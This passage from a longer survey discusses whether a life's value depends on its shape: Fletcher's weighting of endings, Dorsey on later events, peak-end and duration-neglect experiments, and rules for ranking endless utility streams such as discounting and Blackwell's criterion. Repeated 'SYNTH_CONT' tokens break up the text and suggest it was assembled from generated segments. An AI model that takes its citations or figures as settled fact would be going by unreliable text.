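with m greater than 1. If m is 2, Temkin's uphill life is worth 340 and the downhill life 260. Making the beginning worse never helps, because the formula doesn't compare the end with anything earlier.

Fletcher supports the proposal with the example of children born with conditions that kill them very young. It seems better for such a life to go from bad to good than from good to bad, even though these children never reach their prime and are too young for long-term projects that could redeem their suffering. A defender of Velleman could reply that stories still matter in longer lives. Fletcher doesn't deny this, and the example shows only that stories can't explain every preference for an uphill life.

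He also argues directly that endings matter. If you had to choose when to suffer a period of agony, and would immediately forget the choice, you probably wouldn't choose the last moments of your life, even though pain then can't cause any later harm. If two strangers were in equal pain and there was only one dose of painkiller, he thinks there would be some reason to give it to the one who is dying. He would also choose a vet who gives dogs a painful vaccination in the middle of their lives and painless euthanasia at the end over one who gives them a painless vaccination and painful euthanasia.

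Fletcher compares lives with novels, which a bad ending can ruin more easily than a bad chapter in the middle. He denies that this confuses a good story with a good life, since tragedies are excellent stories about lives that go badly. He also uses the comparison to answer Dorsey's example of the two weekends, arguing that the end of a weekend is not the end of a life, just as the end of a chapter is not the end of a novel. Dorsey anticipates this reply by imagining people who exist only from Friday to Sunday, and still sees no difference between the two weekends. Fletcher thinks the uphill weekend would then be better.

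He uses "the end" to mean the end of conscious experience, perhaps only its last few hours. Dying in agony seems no better if the person falls unconscious for a while between the agony and death.

The proposal implies that a good extra hour can make a life worse. Suppose m is 2 and a person's last hour is at 8, which contributes 16. If she lives for another hour at 3, the two hours contribute 8 + 6 = 14. In general, if the last hour is at y, adding another improves the life only if the new hour is above y(m − 1)/m, which here is 4. Fletcher accepts this implication. Some people would rather die while fully aware than live a few more days with only basic sensory pleasure, and he thinks they can be right.

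The same arithmetic is harder to accept for pain. If the last hour is at −8, it contributes −16. Adding an hour at −3 changes this to −8 − 6 = −14, so a doctor could improve a dying patient's life by prolonging it with an hour of milder pain. Averaging has the same fault. Fletcher leaves open whether good and bad endings should have the same extra weight, but weighting them differently doesn't seem to help. If only bad endings get extra weight, the extra hour of pain still improves the life. If only good endings do, the proposal no longer explains why the dying stranger should get the painkiller or why the dog's death should be painless.

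### When later events change earlier moments

Dorsey thinks that the order of good and bad moments can matter even if a life's value is the sum of its momentary values. He gives the example of O. J. Simpson, who won the Heisman Trophy, the main award in American college football, and whose reputation collapsed years later after a murder trial. On Dorsey's view, the award did less for Simpson's well-being at the time than it would have if it had led to lasting success. Similarly, a stranger who wandered into the ceremony and happened to receive the trophy would benefit less at that moment than a player who had worked for years to win it. If the value of each moment already reflects its relations to earlier and later events, we can add these values up.

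*The Narrative Calculus* (Kauppinen 2014) attempts to quantify the value of a good life story. As Raibley summarises it, an event's value is the product of three factors: how much it contributes to the person's present or future goals, how valuable those goals are, and how far she deserves her success by using her own abilities. With invented numbers, a fully deserved victory that contributes 5 to a goal of value 2 is worth 5 × 2 × 1 = 10. If luck reduces the last factor to 0.2, the same victory is worth only 2. Early hard work can also gain value from the success it later makes possible.

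James Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, argues that combining this kind of view with a sum is harder than Dorsey allows. (He is not the Brown whose work on additivity came up earlier.) Relations between events must affect the value of a life only through their effect on momentary well-being, or the sum would leave something out. Dorsey could reply by appealing to simplicity and to the risk of counting the same relation twice.

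But the relations must then work backwards in time. Suppose the trophy makes the athlete arrogant, and a year later he behaves so insufferably at an anniversary party that he loses all his friends. His well-being on the day of the award would then have been lower than it seemed. James Brown finds this implausible, because nobody could know how well a person is doing now until her life is over. He thinks it simpler to say that the later disgrace makes the whole life worse without changing the athlete's well-being on the day of the award.

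In later work, Dorsey defends effects of this kind by considering when a person benefits from getting something she values. If she benefits while she values it, later success can improve an earlier time. If she benefits when it happens, she can improve an earlier time by coming to value what happened then. He adds that the success of a long project seems to affect the value of the years spent on it. James Brown replies that we can explain such judgements by how well the whole period went, without supposing that the value of any moment in it changed.

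He also raises a dilemma about Velleman's two lives. If their equal sums leave out the relations between events, then counting those relations makes the sums unequal, and the preference for the uphill life is no longer puzzling. If the sums already include the relations, Dorsey must say that the lives are equally good. Dorsey could choose the first option and say that both lives sum to 250 before the relations are counted, but that afterward the uphill life sums to, for example, 280 and the downhill life to 230. This is a reasonable way to defend the sum, but it turns the disagreement into one about what makes a moment good, since the order of the adjusted values doesn't matter.

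If improvement is good in itself, we can also ask when the person benefits from it. Stephen Campbell's *When the Shape of a Life Matters* criticises an argument that the shape of a life benefits people without benefiting them at any particular moment. He distinguishes two senses of "shape" and argues that, in one of them, shape can be good or bad for us at particular moments. If an improvement is good for someone when it happens, its value is part of that moment's utility, so when two lives have equal sums, those sums already include the value of any improvements and declines.

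### How atomists explain the preference

Atomists can keep all three theses if they can explain why the uphill life merely seems better. Feldman argues that people enjoy making progress and suffer when they remember what they have lost, so an uphill life usually contains more pleasure. If neither person notices or cares about the direction of their life, Feldman holds that the two lives are equally good. Raibley describes another atomist explanation, that people mistake a more attractive story for a better life.

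Velleman considers the suggestion that people tacitly assume that the highs and lows of adulthood are more extreme than those of childhood. He replies that, if asked, they would say instead that a life that improves is better, other things being equal. This is weak evidence, because people can be wrong about what produces their preferences. Glasgow makes the stronger objection that Feldman overlooks people who notice and care about the direction of their lives but still end up with equal totals, because the pleasure of progress and the pain of loss are already counted in those totals.

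Dorsey tests Feldman's explanation with an invented life that reverses Simpson's. J. O. Nospmis goes to prison at twenty-five for armed robbery and later becomes a celebrated basketball coach. We can suppose that Simpson hates being in jail but doesn't mind that he was once better off. Dorsey still thinks Nospmis's life has something good that Simpson's lacks. An atomist can agree that her later achievements were good for her but deny that their order adds anything. Both sides can then appeal to little except intuition about two lives that are otherwise equal.

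Hersch and Weltman use the atomism described earlier, which counts present facts about the past towards how well someone is doing now. In the case of the two marriages, this suggests that the person whose first marriage recovered may be better off on each later day, because it is then true that the bad years led to this happiness. The two lives would therefore not be equally good from day to day. Unlike Dorsey, Hersch and Weltman don't let later events change earlier well-being, so their view avoids James Brown's objection about the trophy. But the earlier objection still applies, since they can set the numbers to give whatever result they want.

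### Starting from the whole life

One could take the value of the whole life as basic, instead of adjusting the moments, and work out what each moment contributes to it. But there may be several ways to do this. Suppose that years of struggle alone would be worth −5 and a success alone would be worth 8, but the struggle followed by the success it led to is worth 10. Without the struggle, the life would be worth 2 less, so the struggle contributes 2. Without the success, it would be worth 15 less, so the success contributes 15. These contributions add up to 17, although the life is worth 10.

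If we instead credit each part with the change it brings when it happens, the struggle contributes −5 and the success 15, which does add up to 10. But the struggle now counts as bad for the person, although her life would have been worth less without it. Velleman thinks neither method tells us how well she was doing at the time, because that depends on her circumstances then and not on how much that period adds to the final total. Raibley sees an advantage in this, since we don't have to wait until a life ends to say how well one of its days went. He also finds it "somewhat mysterious" that momentary and lifetime well-being are so disconnected.

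Bramble goes further and denies that there is any temporal well-being, meaning well-being at a moment or over a period such as a day or a year. On his view, only a whole life can go well or badly for someone. He gives two arguments in his book. One concerns whether temporal well-being matters in itself; he had argued in earlier work that only lifetime well-being does. In the other, he considers hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories (on which some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them), and argues that there is no credible theory of temporal well-being available.

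Many philosophers assume that a person can have a level of well-being on a particular day. Bradley, for example, says it is sometimes literally true that someone is having a bad day. Bramble could accept that a day was painful or disappointing, and that this affected the person's life, while denying that she had a separate level of well-being on that day. A researcher could still plot how pleasant each moment felt, as Kahneman and colleagues propose, but on Bramble's view the curve would not be a record of well-being.

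If Bramble is right, summing, averaging and discounting momentary well-being all start from numbers that don't exist, and so do theories that consider its slope or how it ends. We would have to compare whole lives directly. We would then lose one of the main practical attractions of summing, which, as Adler argues, is that single periods are easier to judge than entire lives.

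## How people judge past episodes and whole lives

When people look back on an experience, they seem to judge it by a few of its moments. Their overall rating tends to be close to the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. People also seem to take little account of how long the experience lasted, which is called duration neglect.

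*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an early experiment by Carol Varey and Kahneman in which people did not judge episodes by adding up the discomfort. Subjects saw series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, which someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience such as listening to a drill. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. The extra rating raises the sum from 15 to 19, but it lowers the average from 5 to 4.75 and the average of the peak and final ratings from 8 to 6. Across all the series, peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgements, and duration explained only another 3%.

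People judge their own experiences in much the same way. In the film experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe in *Back to Bentham?*, subjects watched sixteen plotless clips, half of them pleasant (such as a coral reef) and half unpleasant (such as an amputation). Each clip had a short version of about 45 seconds and a long one of about two minutes, and each subject saw eight of each. The peak-end average of their moment-by-moment reports correlated at 0.77 with their overall ratings of the pleasant clips and at 0.69 with those of the unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for peak and end, the correlations between duration and overall rating were 0.06 and −0.02.

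Some subjects might have taken "how much displeasure overall" to mean how unpleasant the worst moment was. So in a second version, the researchers asked subjects to help choose clips for a videotape that would cause future viewers as little displeasure as possible. A clip's length plainly matters for that task, but it had no effect on how subjects ranked the clips.

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, found the same pattern in hospital. Patients having a colonoscopy in Toronto reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. The later ratings correlated at 0.67 with the average of peak and end pain, but at only 0.03 with duration. The doctors neglected duration too. Their answers on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic correlated at 0.05 with the length of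 the procedure.

### Choosing the longer pain

Ratings might reflect only how people understand a word like "total", so the cold-water experiment in the 1993 paper used a choice instead. Thirty-two male students at the University of California expected to put a hand in cold water three times. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way, but the water then warmed to about 15°C over another 30 seconds, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant. Half the students had the short trial first. Before the third trial, they chose which of the first two to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the long one.

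Students who wanted to minimise pain would all have chosen the short trial, and students who couldn't tell the trials apart would have split about evenly. The choices also depended on how the long trial ended. For 21 students, discomfort fell by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 14 during the last 30 seconds, on average from 8.5 to 4.4. Of these students, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, so their two trials had about the same peak and end, and five of them chose the long trial.

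Reporting discomfort continuously might have drawn attention to particular moments, so the researchers repeated the experiment without the reports. Of 37 students, 24 chose the long trial. The groups were small, but people made similar choices about noise. They preferred to repeat ten seconds of an unpleasant sound at 78 decibels followed by four seconds at 66, rather than the ten seconds alone. The preference didn't fade over ten choices.

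The students don't seem to have had a good reason for choosing more pain. They all took their hands out as soon as they could, and their relief was greater after the short trial. They simply remembered the long trial as easier. On average, they said it had caused less discomfort overall and had even been less cold at its coldest, which was false.

A mistaken belief that the long trial was shorter doesn't explain the students' choices. Only 17 of the 32 correctly said that it had lasted longer, while six thought it was shorter and nine saw no difference. But their answers about duration had a correlation of 0.16 with their choices, compared with 0.80 for remembered discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake because they don't believe a student would have kept his hand in the slowly warming water if he could have had a dry towel after the first 60 seconds.

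In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people judge an episode by constructing a representative moment for it. The worst and last moments shape this representation, but duration does not, even when the person knows how long the episode lasted. They add that memory evolved to guide animals towards some situations and away from others, which does not require an accurate total. Rats that have had repeated electric shocks show more fear if the shocks were stronger, but not if they were longer.

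### A trial with 682 patients

If a gentler ending improves the memory of a painful procedure, it might also make patients more willing to have the procedure again. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested this in a randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the colonoscope in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The patients didn't know which group they were in.

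| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Overall rating of discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Had another colonoscopy during follow-up | 48% | 53% |

The difference in overall ratings is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Almost nine in ten patients received midazolam, a sedative that can impair memory, but adjusting for the use of anaesthetics did not change the difference. The evidence that the extension increased return visits is much weaker. The raw difference could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for previous colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and abnormal findings. After that adjustment, the extension appeared to raise the odds of returning by 41% (95% confidence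 interval 2% to 96%).

The trial is also a less direct test of whether people prefer more pain to less than the cold-water experiment. The extended procedures lasted less than a minute longer on average (27.6 minutes against 26.8), and their average pain was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7), so total pain was about the same in the two groups. The trial supports the claim that a milder ending improves how people remember an episode, but it can't show that patients preferred more total pain.

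It also casts doubt on whether the peak and the end have a special role. Patients' overall ratings correlated more strongly with average pain over the whole procedure (0.56) than with the peak alone (0.44) or the last three minutes alone (0.33). Their correlation with duration was only 0.10.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from such studies. The average correlation between peak-end scores and overall evaluations was 0.58, which is large, but the average of all moments predicted evaluations about as well. The effect of duration was close to zero. An episode with a high peak and a painful end usually has a high average too, so the two explanations are hard to separate. *Questioning the end effect* (Tully and Meyvis, 2016) argues that people don't inherently give endings too much weight.

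Duration neglect is therefore the more secure finding, at least for the kinds of episode researchers have studied. Most of the early experiments used short episodes in which the subjects were passive, and none mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. The 1993 paper also allows that duration may matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people expect.

Neither rule fully explains the effect of order. People rate pain that rises through levels 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 as worse than steady pain at 4, and steady pain as worse than pain that falls through the same levels from 6 to 2. All three sequences have the same sum and the same average. The peak-end rule gives rising pain a score of 6, which explains why it seems worst, but it gives both of the others a score of 4. People also seem to respond to the direction of change.

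### Rating invented lives

Few people can look back on a whole life from its end, so researchers have instead asked people to rate short descriptions of other people's lives. In three studies reported in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) found that people neglected duration here too. They rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The paper calls this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. People also rated a terrible life as more desirable when some moderately bad years were added, which the paper calls the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps.

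Averaging implies these results in the cases of Hurka's happy man and the woman who suffers for ten years. But it doesn't explain why the effects were weaker when the researchers put the moderately intense years in the middle of a life instead of at the end. The table shows why this matters, using invented numbers for a life of thirty years at 9 and the same life with five years at 6.

| Rule | Thirty years at 9 | Five years at 6 added at the end | Five years at 6 inserted in the middle |
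|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 270 | 300 | 300 |
| Average | 9 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Average of peak and end | 9 | 7.5 | 9 |

The sum rises wherever the extra years are added, and the average falls by the same amount in both places. Only the average of peak and end depends on where they are added. People's ratings thus suggest that endings have extra weight when they judge lives, though this is uncertain for medical procedures. The weight would have to be very large to produce the James Dean effect in an otherwise additive formula. On Fletcher's proposal, if the last year is treated as the end of life, the five extra years would make this life worse only if the last year counted more than eleven times as much as any other.

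Events after death can also change how people rate a life. Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, argue that such events work much like ordinary endings. People can reasonably think a painter's life was more successful because her work became famous after she died, but it is much harder to see how that fame could have made her life happier. If it raises their ratings of her happiness, those ratings can't simply be estimates of how she felt. Their view of how well her life turned out may be influencing their view of how pleasant it was.

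A more recent study, *What makes a life meaningful*, examined ordinary people's judgements of meaning instead. People considered a life more meaningful if the person was successful and competent and pursued valuable goals. Their judgements also depended on the order of events and whether those events formed a coherent whole. This supports Velleman's and Kauppinen's assumption that people care about the story of a life. But someone can think a coherent life is more meaningful without thinking it is better for the person who lives it, so the result doesn't show that people reject summing as a measure of well-being.

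### Errors of memory or judgements of value

Defenders of the sum can use these experiments to explain away some of the intuitions against it. If people judge an episode by a representative moment, they will tend to think that adding mild pleasure makes a wonderful life worse, whether or not it does. The best evidence that judging this way is an error comes from direct comparisons between episodes. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, subjects who had to choose between descriptions of a short and a long painful trial almost always rejected the long one. When people judged such descriptions one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule and implicitly favoured the longer trial. People also agree that duration matters once someone draws their attention to it.

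Seeing both descriptions together helps because people can see that the long trial contains everything in the short one, plus more pain. We could test the James Dean effect the same way by showing people two lives that are identical except that one continues for five more mildly pleasant years. If most people preferred the longer life, the original ratings would be poor evidence for averaging. If they still preferred the shorter one, duration neglect would be a less likely explanation, and it would be more plausible that they really value a life that ends at its best.

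This kind of explanation works less well against the intuition about very long lives of little value. People who choose Haydn's life over the oyster's compare the two directly and are told how much longer the oyster lives, so duration neglect can't explain their choice. Broome suggests that people can't grasp such large numbers, which is a better reason to distrust the choice.

Duration neglect can't explain why people prefer Temkin's uphill life to his downhill one, because the two are equally long. Extra weight for endings might explain it, since the average of peak and end is 90 for the uphill life and 50 for the downhill one. But comparing the two lives directly can't show that the preference is a mistake, because neither contains the other plus something bad. A defender of the sum has to argue that a habit that misleads people about cold water also misleads them here. That argument has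 some force against a bare preference for rising numbers, but none against Velleman's two marriages, because any rule based on peak and end would score the two the same.

The experiments also cast doubt on Kraut's method of settling such disputes, which is to trust people who have experienced both options. Such people may compare only their memories of the options. The students in the cold-water experiment had experienced both trials within the hour, and most chose the one with more pain. Kahneman and colleagues raise the same problem about consent. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain to improve a later memory, yet those who had gone through both versions of a procedure might generally choose the longer one again.

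### Whether an episode can be judged on its own

We can say that someone chose wrongly only if we assume that the recorded pain was what mattered. Kahneman and colleagues accept this, and their theory applies only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant standard for evaluating the outcome. That judgement is harder to make for an isolated episode than it may seem.

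One difficulty is that the record may be incomplete. A patient who reports her pain every minute may also feel fear, hope or curiosity, which a pain scale may not capture. The other difficulty is that an episode affects the rest of the person's life. In a 2010 talk, Kahneman described a man who had enjoyed a recording of a symphony until a terrible screech at the end, which the man said had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman replied that it had ruined only the memory, since the man had already enjoyed the music. But people also experience remembering. If the man was annoyed whenever he thought of the recording, those moments belong in the total for his life, though not in the total for that evening.

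The same applies to the extended colonoscopy. An extra minute at a pain level of 2 adds 2 units of pain. If that minute spares the patient more than 2 units of dread before her next appointment, it reduces the total pain in her life. It could do far more good if a better memory persuaded her to return and the doctor then found a cancer early. An analyst can include these effects by extending the period, but some may still fall outside it unless it covers her whole life.

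This objection is weak for the cold water, because thirty seconds of mild pain in one hand is unlikely to change anything later. It is much stronger for medical procedures, where a choice that looks mistaken over an hour may be sensible over ten years. It does not justify the James Dean effect, because no later experience could make up for the pleasant years that a shorter life leaves out.

The objection isn't an argument against adding either, because it concerns which moments to include, and people who accept it can still add up all of them. In practice the numbers are hard to get, since continuous records of whole lives don't exist and memory is a poor substitute. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, which gives a total without relying on their overall impression. The total still depends on their memory of the average,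 which a bad ending may have distorted.

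## Trajectories without an end

Parfit's Drab Eternity lasts for ever, and theorists often treat an agent with no known final date as if it did too. For such trajectories, the sum usually has no finite value. Compare

(1, 1, 1, 1, …)

(0, 1, 1, 1, …)

After T steps, the trajectories (1, 1, 1, …) and (0, 1, 1, …) have totals of T and T − 1, and both totals grow without bound. If we call both totals infinite, the two trajectories rank as equal, although the first is better at one moment and worse at none. The sum also ranks (1, 1, 1, …) as equal to (2, 2, 2, …), which is better at every moment. Some trajectories have no total, such as 1, −1, 1, −1, …, whose running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

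The axioms for summing also run into trouble. We can turn the first trajectory into the second by lowering its first moment from 1 to 0, which should make it worse, or by putting a neutral step in front, which makes no difference according to the first axiom of Kahneman and colleagues. In a finite life these changes have different results. Lowering the first moment of (1, 1) gives (0, 1), while adding a neutral step gives (0, 1, 1). In this endless life they have the same result, so we can't keep the axiom and also say that lowering a moment always makes a trajectory worse. Kahneman and colleagues avoid the conflict by assuming a longest conceivable duration.

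One response is to keep the sum but use a larger set of numbers, the hyperreals, which include infinite numbers that differ by finite amounts. The first total could then be an infinite number ω and the second ω − 1. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) considers hyperreal sums as an alternative to discounting. Most other proposals change the summing rule instead of the numbers.

### Discounting and the choice of γ

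If no utility is larger than M, the discounted sum of an endless trajectory is at most M/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, the two opening trajectories are worth 10 and 9. The first is worth 1 more than the second at every γ.

Other comparisons depend on γ. Suppose one trajectory has utility 100 at the first step and 0 afterwards, while another has utility 1 at every step. The first is worth 100 and the second 1/(1 − γ), so the second is better only if γ is above 0.99. With γ at 0.98, the second is worth 50, and with γ at 0.995, it is worth 200. Someone who discounts only because endless sums are awkward has no reason to choose one of these values of γ over the other.

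An example in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) shows that choosing a γ very close to 1 doesn't always help. A forest lasts for ever if its users cut it moderately, which gives them a utility of 0.25 at every step. They could instead hold back for n steps, with a utility of 0.1 at each, and then cut at full capacity for n steps, with a utility of 1 at each. The forest would then be gone, and their utility would be 0 for ever. Lauwers's steps are successive generations, but they could equally be stages of one endless trajectory.

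We can compare the plans by multiplying each discounted sum by 1 − γ, so that a constant 0.25 scores 0.25. The plan that destroys the forest then scores 0.1 + 0.9x − x², where x is γⁿ. This score peaks at 0.3025, when x is 0.45. However close γ is to 1, some n brings γⁿ close to 0.45, so some plan for destroying the forest beats preserving it. A more patient user just destroys it later. At γ = 0.99, the best plan has n = 79 and the forest is gone after 158 steps. At γ = 0.999, n is 798 and the forest lasts for 1,596 steps.

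### The average in the long run

The limit average is the value that the average of the first T utilities approaches as T grows. It is 1 for (1, 1, 1, …) and 1/2 for (1, 0, 1, 0, …). In the forest example, preserving the forest scores 0.25 and every plan for destroying it scores 0.

Averaging over finite lives violates the separability of times because those lives can differ in length. Endless trajectories are all equally long, so averaging over them avoids this problem. If two endless trajectories share some moments, changing those moments in the same way in both leaves the difference between their averages unchanged.

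But no finite stretch affects the limit average. The two opening trajectories tie again, at 1. A million years of agony followed by 1 for ever scores the same as 1 from the start, and a million superb years followed by endless neutral time score 0. Infinitely many good moments can also have no effect if they become rare enough. A trajectory with 1 at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0 at all others, has a limit average of 0. So does (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …), although it is above neutral at every moment.

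Some trajectories have no limit average. Suppose utility is 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. The average is near 2/3 at the end of each late block of ones and near 1/3 at the end of each late block of zeros, so it never converges.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance* (Marinacci, 1998) gives the lower limit of the average as the standard criterion without discounting, which is 1/3 here. This criterion gives every bounded trajectory a value, but the value of the sum of two trajectories can differ from the sum of their values. Swapping the ones and zeros produces a second trajectory that also scores 1/3, but adding the two step by step gives a constant 1, which scores 1 rather than 2/3.

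Maximizing the limit average can also lead a person to wait for ever. Suppose she receives nothing until she stops waiting, and if she stops at step n, she receives n/(n + 1) at every step from then on. Stopping at step 9 gives a limit average of 0.9, and stopping at step 99 gives 0.99. Stopping later is always better, because the payoff is higher and a finite wait doesn't lower the limit average. But if she always waits one more step to improve her result, she never stops and gets 0, the worst result, so no plan is best.

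### Comparing running totals

Two trajectories with infinite totals can still differ in a meaningful way. The running total of (1, 1, 1, …) is always 1 ahead of the running total of (0, 1, 1, …), which seems a good reason to call the first trajectory better. Overtaking criteria generalise this idea. Under the version known as catching up, one trajectory is at least as good as another if, from some step on, its running total is never lower. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2025) traces this version to two papers of 1965.

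Finite stretches can affect the ranking under this criterion, but they don't affect the limit average. Suppose three trajectories start differently and then stay at 0.5 forever. The first starts with 3,001 steps at 0.3, the second with 2,000 steps at 0.2, and the third with 1,000 steps at 0.1 followed by 1,000 at 0.3. Compared with a constant 0.5, they lose 600.2, 600 and 600 units. Catching up therefore ranks the second and third as equal and the first slightly below them, although all three have a limit average of 0.5.

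It fails when neither running total stays ahead of the other. Let u be (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) and v be (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …).

| Running total after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| v | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Ahead | u | v | u | v | u | v |

Neither total stays ahead, so the criterion doesn't rank either u or v above the other. They aren't equally good under the criterion either, because that would require their totals to be the same from some point on.

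Variants of the criterion rank closer cases differently. The running total of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is 1 higher than that of (0, 1, 0, 1, …) after every odd step and equal after every even step. The catching-up criterion therefore ranks the first trajectory higher. A variant that compares the totals only after every second step ranks the two equally, which seems to suit a patient agent better, because the trajectories differ only in the order of the moments within each pair.

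Lauwers shows that this kind of patience has a cost. If order within pairs never matters, the following are all equally good:

a = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

b = (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

c = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

Koopmans's argument includes a condition called stationarity, under which removing a shared first step doesn't change a ranking. Removing the first 0 from b and c leaves (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), so these must also be equally good. The second is a, which is as good as c. So (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) would have to be as good as c, which is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), although it is better at the first step and the same at every other.

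Overtaking also fails to solve the problem of endless waiting. Stopping at step 10 instead of step 9 loses 0.9 at step 9 and then gains 1/110 at every later step. After 99 such gains the totals are equal, and from then on the later stop is ahead. The same happens with every further delay, though the later stop takes more steps to catch up.

The overtaking criterion also can't give each trajectory a number that reflects its rank, so anyone who uses it has to work with comparisons alone. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no real-valued function preserves the overtaking ranking.

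### Letting the discount factor approach 1

Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ gives a weighted average of the utilities, because the weights then add up to 1. If γ is the constant chance of surviving each step, this average equals the expected total utility divided by the expected number of steps.

As γ approaches 1, the weighted average approaches the limit average, provided that the limit average exists. Nakamura credits the result to the mathematician Georg Frobenius in 1880. To see why it holds, write μ_T for the average of the first T utilities and rearrange the discounted sum:

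(1 − γ)(u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …) = (1 − γ)²(μ₁ + 2γμ₂ + 3γ²μ₃ + …)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the running averages. The first ten running averages have about 30% of the weight at γ = 0.9 and about 0.5% at γ = 0.99. The closer γ is to 1, the more the result depends on late running averages, which are close to the limit average. For (0, 1, 0, 1, …), the discounted value is γ/(1 + γ). This is 0.474 at γ = 0.9 and 0.497 at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1.

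Multiplying by 1 − γ shrinks finite differences, so a lead of 1 becomes 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. David Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) preserves these differences by treating the undiscounted case as a limit of discounted ones. By Blackwell's criterion, an option is best if there is some threshold below 1 such that the option has the highest discounted sum at every γ between the threshold and 1.

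The criterion prefers 1 at every step to 100 once, because the first is worth more whenever γ is above 0.99. It also prefers (1, 1, 1, …) to (0, 1, 1, …), although their limit averages are the same. If a trajectory eventually repeats itself, its discounted sum has the form

a/(1 − γ) + b + a remainder that shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1

Here a is the limit average, and b measures finite gains and losses. For (5, 1, 1, 1, …), a is 1 and b is 4. As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, so the trajectory with the larger a ranks higher. If both trajectories have the same a, the one with the larger b ranks higher.

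If b is also the same, the remainder decides the ranking, which leaves a slight impatience. The discounted sum of (1, 0, 0, …) is 1 and that of (0, 1, 0, …) is γ, so Blackwell's criterion ranks the first higher, although the two contain the same moments in a different order. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) defines this criterion for endless utility sequences under the name "patient limit" and includes it among the rankings that ignore finite reordering, but this pair is a counterexample. We can remove the impatience by comparing only the limit of the difference between the two discounted sums as γ approaches 1. Here the difference is 1 − γ, which approaches 0, so the trajectories tie. The trajectories u and v in the table also tie, because the difference between their discounted sums is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which approaches 0 too.

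Blackwell's criterion works best in a finite Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states and actions in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that such a process always has a policy that is optimal by Blackwell's criterion, and that this policy also has the highest long-run average. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every such process has a "Blackwell discount factor", above which any policy that is optimal under discounting is also optimal by Blackwell's criterion. This factor exists because there are only finitely many fixed policies to compare, and the difference between the discounted values of any two changes sign only finitely often as γ rises.

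*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that criteria less demanding than Blackwell's can be "underselective", meaning they accept policies that Blackwell's would reject. For example, a policy that wastes a hundred steps before starting the best routine has the same long-run average as one that starts it at once.

These guarantees don't cover the forest, where n can be any number and there are infinitely many plans. Preserving the forest beats each plan for destroying it once γ is close enough to 1 (above about 0.995 for the plan with n = 79). But at any such γ, some plan with a larger n does better than preserving the forest. So preservation wins every separate comparison by Blackwell's criterion but isn't the best option at any γ near 1. In the waiting problem, the best time to stop likewise moves later without limit as γ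 approaches 1. It is step 3 at γ = 0.9 and step 31 at γ = 0.999.

### Why no rule meets every condition

Each of these rules gives up something that we might reasonably want, and a series of theorems shows that this is unavoidable. Economists usually state the theorems for an endless line of generations, each with its own utility. Zame notes that the same mathematics applies to one perfectly patient agent with an endless series of payoffs. For the moments of a single trajectory, the conditions are:

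- **Completeness and transitivity.** As with the lengths of rods, any two trajectories are comparable and the comparisons are transitive.
- **Strong Pareto.** A trajectory that is better than another at some moment and worse at none is better overall.
- **Finite anonymity.** Exchanging the utilities of two moments leaves the trajectory equally good.
- **Continuity.** If one trajectory is better than another, it remains better after changes that are small enough at every moment.

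Finite anonymity combines temporal neutrality with the view that order doesn't matter. Someone who prefers lives that improve over time will therefore reject it even if they give every date the same weight.

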